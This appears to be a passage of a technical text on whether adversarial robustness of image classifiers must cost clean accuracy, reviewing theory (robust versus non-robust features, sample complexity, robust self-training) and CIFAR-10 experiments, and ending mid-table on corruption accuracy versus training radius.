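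The theorem by Morris and colleagues does not contradict this result. They prove that, for data with sufficiently smooth densities, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times √ε of the boundary of the best clean one, or within a constant times ε in smoother cases. The distribution in this example has no such density because its strong feature takes only two values. The constant also typically grows with the number of features. Moreover, close boundaries don't guarantee similar accuracy. In the example, the average weak features of the two classes are only 0.06 apart, so moving a boundary very slightly can change most of the answers.

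### Robust and non-robust features

Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a robust feature and the weak ones non-robust. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the distinction into definitions that also apply to photographs. A feature is any function g that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if

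E( y · g(x) ) ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

which means that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after the worst permitted change to each input:

E( min over permitted δ of y · g(x + δ) ) ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can push this second quantity below zero.

In the example, the strong feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label and each weak feature has about 0.03. An attack at ε = 0.06 lowers these to 0.84 and −0.03, so each weak feature now points to the wrong class. At ε = 0.01, the weak features would still have a correlation of 0.02 and count as robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the attack's budget and norm as well as the data.

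### What adversarial training learns

Theorem 2.1 limits what any classifier can achieve, but it doesn't show which classifier training will find. Theorem 2.2 shows this for one simple type, the soft-margin support vector machine. This linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total as its prediction. Training penalises large weights and any example whose total is not on the correct side of zero by at least 1.

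The theorem assumes slightly stronger weak features than the example does, with η at least 4/√d (0.04 for 10,000 features), and it requires p to be at most 0.975. Ordinary training then gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η. Adversarial training gives a classifier that uses only the strong feature, and its clean and robust accuracy both equal p for any budget below 1.

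The first result holds because the weak features are interchangeable. The best solution gives them equal weight, so they act as one pooled feature, which is right far more often than x₁. A classifier that put most of its weight on x₁ would have a loss of at least 0.016 × (1 − p), from the examples where x₁ is wrong. Using only the pooled feature brings the loss below 0.0004, which is lower whenever 1 − p is at least 0.025. This gives the limit of 0.975 on p.

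Under attack the sums change. The worst ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier lowers the correct label's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Giving a weak feature a positive weight w raises that score by ηw on average, but lets the attacker take away εw. Once ε exceeds η, the feature does more harm than good, and training sets its weight to zero. (The published proof gets the mean of this term wrong and asks for ε ≥ 2η. With the mean corrected, the argument works from ε ≥ η.)

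Under adversarial training, then, a feature helps only if its correlation with the label is roughly ε or more. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) reached a matching result in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* for two classes with normally distributed features. The best linear classifier against an ℓ∞ attack shrinks every feature's mean towards zero by ε and drops the features whose mean was smaller than ε.

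Tsipras and colleagues looked for this threshold in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST, with each pixel as a feature. After ordinary training, even pixels that correlated very weakly with the label had some weight. Some of those correlations may have been due to chance in the sample. After adversarial training at ε = 0.2, only pixels above a certain correlation had any weight.

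They then ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label and trained ordinary classifiers on only the highest-ranked ones. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. With only a few of the strongest pixels, ordinary training produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did, so choosing the features was enough to get robustness in this task.

The accuracy figures from this experiment are less reliable than the pattern of weights. On test images, the ordinary classifier has 92.10% clean and 14.95% robust accuracy. The paper reports 70.05% clean and 74.65% robust accuracy for the adversarially trained classifier, which is impossible on the same images because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the loss of clean accuracy on test images is unknown. The figures for training images are at least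 possible. With adversarial training, clean accuracy falls from 98.38% to 94.05% and robust accuracy rises from 13.69% to 76.05%.

### What the proof assumes

The first premise is that no classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust. If p were 1, the strong feature alone would give 100% clean and robust accuracy, so the two goals would not conflict. Standard training might still not find the classifier that relies on that feature alone. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar distribution on which many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Standard training finds a fragile one, and only adversarial training finds one that is also perfectly robust, with no loss of accuracy.

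The budget must also be large enough to overcome the weak signal. In the example, the theorem covers budgets of 0.06 and above. At a budget of 0.01, the combined classifier has 99.9% clean accuracy and 99.1% robust accuracy. This fits the pattern on CIFAR-10, where training at very small radii reduces clean accuracy only slightly, though that alone doesn't show that the cause is the same.

The conflict also depends on having many weak features. With 100 of them instead of 10,000, their average would be right only 62% of the time. The strong feature would then be the best predictor with or without an attacker, so a robust classifier would lose no accuracy by relying on it.

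The result also depends on the ℓ∞ norm. Shifting 10,000 features by 0.06 each is a small change in that norm, but its ℓ2 length is 6, while reversing the strong feature takes an ℓ2 length of only 1. Against an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1, the average of the weak features still has 97.7% accuracy, while the strong feature alone has 0%. The weak features, which were fragile under the ℓ∞ attack, are now the robust ones, and their average beats the strong feature at every ℓ2 budget.

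Some other distributions do have a conflict under ℓ2, while others do not. Dobriban and colleagues studied two normally distributed classes with the same spread in every direction. If the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust, but if one class is more common, no classifier is best at both. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, found a trade-off with equally common classes and unlimited data when the features have different variances. With equal variances and independent features, standard training was already optimally robust.

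### What it leaves open about photographs

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states the trade-off informally as a claim that distributions with this property exist. This doesn't establish that photographs form such a distribution. Applying the theorem to CIFAR-10 would require showing that the robust features of its pictures can't identify the classes as well as all the features together, and nobody can determine this by examining a trained network.

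Ilyas and colleagues showed that photographs contain useful non-robust features. They altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it a randomly chosen class, and relabelled the picture with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal test set, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

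A few robust features may have leaked into the random version, so a second version is the stricter test. It relabeled every picture of one class as the same other class. The robust features then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but accuracy on the normal test set was still 43.7%. The tiny alterations must therefore have carried information about the classes that also applies to new photographs.

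That supports the proof's premise that useful fragile features exist, but not its premise that robust features alone give lower accuracy. Some adversarial examples may not involve useful fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of network weights. Removing a blind spot need not reduce clean accuracy, because the network loses no useful information.

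Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) object instead to the definition of robust accuracy. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, they argue that a change shouldn't count as an attack if it alters the true label. They take a reference classifier, such as human vision, and count only changes that leave its answer the same. They prove that no trade-off exists if the reference is the most accurate classifier possible.

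Under this definition, most of the errors in the example would not count as errors. After the attack at 0.06, a typical input with y = +1 and x₁ = +1 has features that favour the label −1 by more than three million to one, so even the best clean classifier changes its answer. But a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after an attack, and people can usually see that at the standard budgets. So for photographs the objection seems to apply to only some of the errors, such as those on the invalid CIFAR-10 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

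Suggala and colleagues also prove that the trade-off disappears under the usual definition if the best clean classifier never changes its prediction within the budget. They leave open whether MNIST and CIFAR-10 meet this condition at the budgets researchers use.

The most intuitive objection is that people are both accurate and robust, so a classifier with both properties must exist for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues give two replies. One is that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use fragile features that people ignore, which would make human vision an instance of the trade-off. The other is that people are not perfectly robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which small ℓ2 changes to high-resolution photographs fooled people, especially when the changes were designed to fool a robust network.

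Their other reply is that today's networks may depend on fragile features even if a perfect and robust classifier exists. Adversarial training would stop the networks from using those features, and accuracy would fall. This is plausible, but they can then no longer claim that the loss is unavoidable. If such a classifier exists, the theorem doesn't apply to photographs, and a method that made better use of the robust features could recover the lost accuracy.

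## Whether the conflict is inevitable on real data

A classifier that is both accurate and robust on photographs might exist even if adversarial training fails to find it. The loss of clean accuracy would then come from too little data, too simple a network or a poor training method, and researchers could hope to eliminate that loss. If no such classifier exists, they can only decide how much accuracy to give up in exchange for robustness.

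### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that such a classifier exists because images of different classes are far apart. For every training and test image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the smallest distances.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Training to training | Test to training |
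|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

A budget of 0.031 is the usual 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 54 steps apart, so an attacker limited to 8 steps can't move either image even halfway to the other. The SVHN and ImageNet figures exclude a few bad examples, mostly duplicates with contradictory labels.

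Now suppose that any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i) / r,

and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest value. It is always right, even under attack:

1. An image x of class y has f_y(x) = 0, and its value for every other class is at least 2.
2. Moving x by less than r changes each of these values by less than 1.
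3. The value for y therefore stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the answer is still y.

A function like this, whose output can change only at a limited rate near the data, is called locally Lipschitz. If 0.212 were the true gap between the CIFAR-10 classes, r would be 0.106, or 27/255, and the classifier would have 100% accuracy on clean images and 100% robust accuracy at more than three times the usual attack budget.

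But 0.212 is only the gap within a sample. The classifier in the proof relies on the distance to every image that could belong to a class, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since the test sets contain none, so they still expect high accuracy and robustness on those sets.

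That conclusion doesn't follow, because a sample from the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, although the conflict there is certain. Points with thousands of coordinates tend to be far apart whatever their labels. In the version with 10,000 weak features, any two examples differ by a random amount in each feature, and the largest of 10,000 random differences is almost never small. By a rough calculation, the closest pair with different labels in a sample of 50,000 is about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the budget of 0.06 at which the theorem applies.

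Yang and colleagues controlled for this by assigning labels at random, and the gaps between the real classes were larger than those between the random ones. Distance between images is therefore related to their labels, but that is far from enough to give a robust classifier for new images. They also object that the theorem needs a budget larger than the separation between classes, whereas real budgets are much smaller. This confuses two distances. The theorem compares the budget with the distance between class averages, which is 0.06 in the example, while their table gives the distance between the closest individual images.

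They also trained networks with the test images included. On CIFAR-10, this gave 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy. An ordinary architecture can therefore represent a function that classifies nearly all 60,000 images correctly even under attack. Because the training data included the test images, this doesn't show that a good classifier exists for new photographs. Human vision is still the best evidence for that, though even people would fail on the attacked CIFAR-10 images that no longer show their original object.

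### Whether networks are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, takes human vision as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, and suggests that such a classifier may have to be more complex than one that is only accurate. In one example, each feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and has the opposite sign otherwise. With 40,000 features, their sum is on average 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is wrong only about 3 times in 100,000. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000, which is enough to reverse its sign, while random noise of the same size does almost no harm.

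Every linear classifier has substantial robust error on this data, but a slightly more complex classifier solves the problem completely. It rounds each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up, which undoes any change smaller than 1. Nakkiran also proves a trade-off among linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1. Using more features lowers such a classifier's clean error but raises its robust error. This trade-off comes from the restriction to simple classifiers, and unlimited data would not remove it.

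Rounding adds little complexity, but a second example shows that robustness can require far more. The input is a string of random bits, and the label is a function of those bits that takes exponential time to compute. One extra feature, small enough for an attacker to erase, gives the label directly. An ordinary classifier uses that feature and is always right, while a robust one has to compute the function. Nakkiran considers such a hard function unlikely in nature and suggests that a more realistic one might only be too hard for networks of a certain size.

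Current networks are complex enough to fit their training images robustly. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained networks that fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly almost perfectly, even for ℓ2 changes of length 1, but did far worse on test images. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity does not currently limit robustness, but note that a network able to fit 50,000 images robustly may still be too small for the whole distribution.

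Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that, even when classes are well separated, a network may need a size exponential in the number of input dimensions to be robust on new data, while fitting the training set robustly takes an exponentially smaller network. If the data vary in only a few dimensions, as many researchers suspect of photographs, the size needed for robustness on new data is exponential in that smaller number.

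### How far the best boundary moves

Morris and colleagues put no limit on the classifier's complexity. They show that the best robust boundary lies within a distance of order √ε of the best clean boundary, which separates the regions where each class is more common. If the clean boundary is smooth, the distance is at most of order ε.

The difference between √ε and ε comes out of the proof. Suppose the robust classifier gives class A some territory that reaches a distance D past the clean boundary, where class B is more common. Cut a ball of radius r out of that territory and give it to B. For each unit of volume:

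- robust error falls by an amount proportional to D, because B's lead over A grows with distance from the clean boundary;
- robust error rises by an amount proportional to ε/r, because the edge of the ball is a new boundary for the attacker to exploit.

The classifier was already the best possible, so the gain can't exceed what is lost. If the clean boundary has corners, the ball must have a radius of about D to stay on one side of the boundary, so D is at most about ε/D, and therefore at most about √ε. Along a smooth boundary, the radius can stay fixed as D shrinks, so D is at most about ε.

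The effect of such a move on clean accuracy depends on how many examples lie between the two boundaries. If a classifier uses a single feature with mean +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, and standard deviation 1, moving the threshold from 0 to 0.03 changes the answer for about 1.2% of examples. If it instead averages 10,000 such features, the standard deviation drops to 0.01, and the same move changes the answer for a quarter of all examples.

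The constant matters too, since in the smooth case it is proportional to the number of features. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the number of features times ε is about 96, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Unless the rest of the constant is very small, the bound allows the boundary to be anywhere.

The bound becomes informative only as ε approaches zero, whereas the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues proved starts once ε is large enough to reverse the weak features. When ε is small enough, neither result predicts a serious loss.

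Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, in which the number of examples must grow like 1/ε raised to a power between 1.5 and 3 times the number of features. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, even the smaller power gives about 10^6,900 images, ignoring constants. A good robust classifier may therefore exist but require far more data than any real training set contains.

### How much data a robust classifier needs

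The requirement can be much milder on simple data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes with opposite means, θ and −θ, and random noise of the same size in every feature. In an example with 10,000 features, each entry of θ is +1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5.

A learner with a single training example can multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight then contains a signal of size 1 and noise of size 5. Over 10,000 features the noise largely cancels, and clean accuracy is above 99.9%. But an attacker can exploit every weight, and the noise makes the weights about four times as large on average as they should be. If the attacker can change each feature by 0.5, robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging ten training examples reduces the noise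 in the weights, and robust accuracy rises to about 99.5%.

In general, one example is enough for high clean accuracy in this model, while high robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, where d is the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, so reducing that error requires more data rather than a better training method.

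In their second model, each feature takes only two values, and the extra data requirement disappears if the classifier rounds its input first, as in Nakkiran's example. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white. Adding only a rounding step to an MNIST network made it almost as robust at a budget of 0.1 as the best networks of the time. This may be why even large budgets lower clean accuracy so little on MNIST.

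Prach and Lampert show that the gap can be exponential, in a theorem they call "No Free Robustness". For a training set of 50,000 examples, their construction needs only 23 features. The first 22 are random signs, which gives about 4.2 million combinations, each with a fixed, randomly chosen label. The last feature is tiny and always has the same sign as the label.

1. A classifier that knows the table is always right, and it stays right under any change smaller than 1 if it rounds its input.
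2. A classifier that reads only the last feature is also always right on clean examples, and it is trivial to learn.
3. An attacker can set the last feature to zero. The learner must then rely on the table, of which 50,000 examples show at most 1.2%. For the rest it can only guess, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible tables, is at most 50.6%.

The data is nearly the same as in Nakkiran's second example, but the obstacle is different. Nakkiran's function is too slow to compute even for someone who knows it, whereas here a computer could look up the answer at once if it had the table.

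Similar photographs usually show the same thing, unlike entries in a random table. Prach and Lampert also prove that whenever a robust classifier exists, a finite training set is enough to get 99% robust accuracy by copying the label of the nearest training example. By their formula, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would need more than 10^3,700 images. These theorems are compatible with almost any answer on real data, so the experiments matter more.

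In those experiments, Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept the total computation the same. They measured certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof rules out any change of answer within the budget, here an ℓ2 length of 36/255. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points, while extra computation on the same data helped much less. The networks had a special design that makes certification easy, so the 5-point gain may not carry over to adversarial training, although additional images have produced large gains there too.

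They also looked in real data for a counterpart to the tiny feature in their theorem. They split the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between images each accounts for. Removing the 512 strongest patterns left only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. The 16 strongest patterns account for 72% of the variation, yet a network that used only these reached just 43% test accuracy. When they removed only the patterns in between, ordinary training reached 86% clean accuracy and robust training only 35% certified accuracy.

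CIFAR-10 therefore has faint patterns that are easy to learn from and strong ones that are not. This is consistent with a shortage of data, but also with the possibility that the robust patterns cannot identify the classes as well as all the patterns together, even with unlimited data.

### How correct extra data can raise clean error

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy more easily than it explains the fall in clean accuracy. Ordinary training reaches about 95% clean accuracy with the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so they contain enough information for that level of accuracy. Adversarial training adds altered copies with correct labels, which one would not expect to lower clean accuracy.

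*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can. Its simplest example is a linear predictor with three features. The true rule is y = x₁ + 2x₃, with no noise, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 2).

1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct answer 2. Many sets of weights fit it. Training chooses the one with the smallest Euclidean length, (0, 0, 2).
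2. Now add the example (1, 1, 0), with the correct answer 1. The shortest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 2).
3. The first weight has improved, from 0 to ½ when it should be 1. The second has got worse, from the correct value of 0 to ½.
4. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and the average of x₁² is 1, while that of x₂² is 10. The mean squared error on clean data was 1 × 1² = 1. It is now 1 × (½)² + 10 × (½)² = 2.75.

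Clean error has nearly tripled, although both answers were correct and a perfect predictor fits both examples. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the first two true weights and λ₁ and λ₂ for the average squares of the first two features. The extra example does harm exactly when

λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂),

provided that θ₁ + θ₂ is positive. Here the two sides are 10 and 3. The cause is a mismatch between what training minimises and what matters for accuracy. Training prefers short weights and treats an error in x₂ like an error in x₁, but errors in x₂ are ten times as costly. If all features had the same average square, the extra example could not raise clean error. Nor could it if the data determined every weight: a third example, (1, −1, 0) with the answer 1, would bring the error down to zero.

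The added example is not a small change to the original one, so this is not adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues give a closer analogy, a curve-fitting problem in which the true function is a staircase. With few training points, a smooth curve through them is almost a straight line, which is roughly right everywhere. Adding slightly shifted copies of each point, with the correct heights, forces the curve to be flat around each point. The curve then fits better there but has large errors where training points are rare.

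On this account, the loss of clean accuracy should disappear with enough data. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training did shrink as Raghunathan and colleagues added labelled images. This seems to conflict with the finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training helps clean accuracy when images are few and hurts it when they are many. Both findings may be right, but for different amounts of data. Raghunathan and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the loss of accuracy first grows with more data and then vanishes, while for large perturbations it remains however much data there is. The gap on CIFAR-10 was still shrinking at 50,000 images, so more data might eliminate it or only reduce it.

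### Robust self-training

If the trouble is that training picks the wrong one of many predictors that fit, a better rule for choosing might avoid it. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a method that other researchers had introduced to raise robust accuracy, called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a second network on both sets, with a loss that rewards correct answers on clean images and on attacked ones.

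The labels from the ordinary network are mostly right, and they keep the second network's predictions close to the first's on typical images. In the linear case, the method chooses among predictors that fit the labelled data and whose predictions don't change under the permitted perturbations. It picks the one whose predictions are closest, on average over the unlabelled data, to the ordinary predictor's.

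In the three-feature example, this rule still requires the first two weights to add up to 1 but counts an error in x₂ ten times as heavily. The resulting weights are (10/11, 1/11, 2), with a clean error of 0.09, compared with 1 for ordinary training and 2.75 for the shortest weights.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in this linear setting, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary predictor, and its robust error equals its clean error. Clean error can't rise because the true predictor is among the candidates, and moving from any starting point to the nearest candidate can't increase the distance to it. The theorem assumes noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data.

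They then tried the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, using a WideResNet-28-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
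| Adversarial training | none | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | none | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Robust self-training recovered 4.5 of those points and raised robust accuracy by 12.7 points. However, an ordinary network trained with the same unlabelled images, which is the fair comparison, still had 4.6 points higher clean accuracy. In the linear theorem the loss of clean accuracy disappears, but here it only became much smaller.

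Training for robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts did not lower clean accuracy, even without robust self-training. Ordinary training gave 94.6% clean accuracy, training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts gave 95.0%, and robust self-training gave 95.8%. Robustness therefore need not lower accuracy, and whether it does depends heavily on which changes the network has to resist.

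### What better training recovers with the same data

Other experiments kept the training images the same and changed the training method. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was 99.84% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.51% accurate on test images, whereas an ordinary network scored 100% and 93.81%. Nearly all of the difference between the networks appeared on new images, so the researchers tried dropout, a standard technique against overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training.

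On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Its clean accuracy was 4.0 points below that of an ordinary network when neither used dropout, and 2.6 points below when both did. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy there by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run with a ten-step attack, so the SVHN result is stronger evidence than the small differences on CIFAR-10.

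Part of the loss in accuracy may come from attacking some training images too strongly. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet and a training radius of 8/255. They identified boundary samples, which the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack of only 0.8/255. They then reduced the perturbation of these images to 0.8/255 or to zero and kept it at 8/255 for the others.

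Weakening the attacks on the boundary samples hardly changed robust accuracy, and clean accuracy improved when the perturbation was set to 0.8/255. Weakening the attacks on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

Wang, Ye and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between changes in the input and changes in the network's internal representation. A simpler reading is that the network had little chance of becoming robust to perturbations of 8/255 around an image when a perturbation a tenth that size could change its prediction, so training on the full attack mainly distorted its decision boundary. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. But because the data and architecture stayed the same, at least some of the usual loss in accuracy is due to the training method.

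Their complete method produced only small gains. It combines weaker attacks on boundary samples with a penalty that encourages predictions to change evenly between altered versions of an image. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. Hou and Liu's ordinary network of the same type had a clean accuracy of 95.09%, so the method recovered less than one of the roughly twelve points lost.

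On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose more, from 56.56% to 58.53%, but an earlier method that also penalises inconsistent predictions had the same clean accuracy and nearly the same robust accuracy. The boundary samples may therefore have contributed little to the gain.

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train one copy of a network on clean images and another on attacked ones, and periodically restart both from a running average of their weights. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than single-network training gives. Separating the two objectives should help if a single network suffers from having to follow both at every step.

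### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about how the loss of clean accuracy should respond to improvements.

| Explanation | More data | Larger network | Better training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier is both accurate and robust | Loss falls to a fixed minimum | Same minimum | Same minimum |
| Networks are too simple | Little help at a fixed size | Loss shrinks, possibly very slowly | Little help at a fixed size |
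| Robust learning needs more data | Loss shrinks, possibly very slowly | Little help alone | Limited help without new data |
| Training picks the wrong predictor among those that fit | Loss shrinks and can vanish | Depends on which predictor training then prefers | Loss can vanish with the same labelled data |

Adding training data has been the most successful remedy so far. Twenty million generated images raised one method's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about seven points and also raised its robust accuracy. Enlarging the network has worked less well, since Hou and Liu's much wider network did not reliably shrink the loss of accuracy. This is evidence against network simplicity as the main cause at present, but the theorem by Li and colleagues leaves open the possibility that size will matter more once data is plentiful.

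New training methods have recovered about one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra images, and more on SVHN. Robust self-training did much better, but it used half a million extra images, so its success supports the idea that the trade-off comes from limited data at least as much as the idea that training picks the wrong predictor.

A fixed minimum is harder to test, because a loss that shrinks slowly looks the same as one about to level off. The scaling law for CIFAR-10 predicts a ceiling on robust accuracy, but a classifier could reach that ceiling without losing any accuracy on clean images.

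To settle whether the conflict is inevitable, researchers would need to train an ordinary and a robust network of the same design on the same images, and measure how the gap in clean accuracy changes as both the dataset and the networks grow. The CIFAR-10 results of Raghunathan and colleagues provide one such measurement, a gap of 4.6 percentage points with about 550,000 images, most of them labelled by another network.

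## What happens to corruption accuracy as the training radius grows

Before 2021, researchers disagreed about whether adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images. Ford and colleagues found gains on CIFAR-10-C with the ℓ∞ networks of Mądry and colleagues. But Rusak, Schott and colleagues found losses of about 10 points on ImageNet-C in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020).

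| Network | All corruptions, ordinary training | All corruptions, adversarial training | Without noise, ordinary training | Without noise, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 42.3 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 47.9 | 35.9 |
| AlexNet | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.9 | 23.1 |

AlexNet is the exception because it used universal adversarial training, in which the attacker looks for a single change that fools the network on any picture, instead of a separate change for each picture. Its small gain comes entirely from the noise corruptions.

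The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a worse classifier in general. Its clean accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary network in the same test, so it lost more accuracy on clean images than on corrupted ones. That would fit a training radius that was too large for the purpose.

Neither side had varied the training radius. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested published robust networks on corruptions without retraining them. The networks' developers had chosen the radius to resist attacks. Rusak and colleagues tuned the strength of the random noise in their own training method, and called it a crucial setting, but they didn't tune the radius in adversarial training.

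### One network for each radius

Kireev and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10 at each of several radii. They augmented the training images only with flips and crops, so that none would resemble a test corruption. They then measured accuracy on all 15 corruptions at all five severities.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, corruption accuracy rises from about 74.6% with ordinary training to 82.7% at a radius of 1/255, then falls to 73.8% at 8/255. The network trained at 1/255 makes about a third fewer errors on corrupted images than the ordinary one, but its clean accuracy is 1.8 points lower, at 93.3%.

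Kireev and colleagues trained with the single-step FGSM attack at small radii, but switched to ten steps of PGD at 8/255 and 10/255 to avoid the overfitting to FGSM that Mądry and colleagues had seen at large radii. The switch could have caused part of the fall in corruption accuracy, although a later experiment that used PGD at every radius found a fall of similar size.

Training on a mix of 75% attacked and 25% clean pictures did about as well as training on attacked pictures alone, while mixes with 25% or 50% attacked pictures did worse. So adding clean pictures to training with a large radius can't easily replace training with a small one.

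For the ℓ2 norm, they published the accuracy on every corruption at every radius. The group columns below are averages of those figures.

| ℓ2 training radius | All 15 corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 74.8 | 86.3 | 79.2 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 63.0 | 77.1 | 87.3 | 81.5 |
| 0.05 | 81.9 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| 0.08 | 83.1 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
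| 0.1 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 82.6 |
| 0.15 | 83.3 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 82.1 |
| 0.2 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 81.2 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 82.9 | 82.0 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| 1 | 73.7 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 69.9 | 71.0 |

(The paper seems to have swapped the snow figures for radii 0 and 0.01. Exchanging them brings the average at 0.01 into line with the published one and makes the figure at 0 agree with another table in the paper, so the weather column uses the corrected order.)

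The peak is broad, with radii from 0.08 to 0.15 effectively tied, because corruption accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 points when Kireev and colleagues repeated a closely related training method with three random seeds. The differences at larger radii are much too large for chance. At 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, corruption accuracy is 4 points below the peak but still well above the ordinary network's. At a radius of 1, it is slightly below the ordinary network's.

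The usual ℓ∞ budget harms corruption accuracy more than the usual ℓ2 budget because it allows a much larger change, with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which exceeds every ℓ2 radius in the table. An ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 0.22, and the network trained at that radius has almost the same corruption accuracy as the one trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.2. The two norms therefore have similar effects when their radii are compared by ℓ2 length.

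Training with a small radius improves accuracy more on badly corrupted images than on mildly corrupted ones. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, accuracy at the mildest severity is 91.1%, compared with 87.6% for the ordinary network. At the worst severity it is 71.8%, compared with 57.9%.

### The best radius for each corruption

No single radius is best for every corruption. Here are the best ℓ2 radii, with the accuracy of the ordinary network followed by the accuracy at the best radius:

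| Best radius | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | brightness, fog, contrast |
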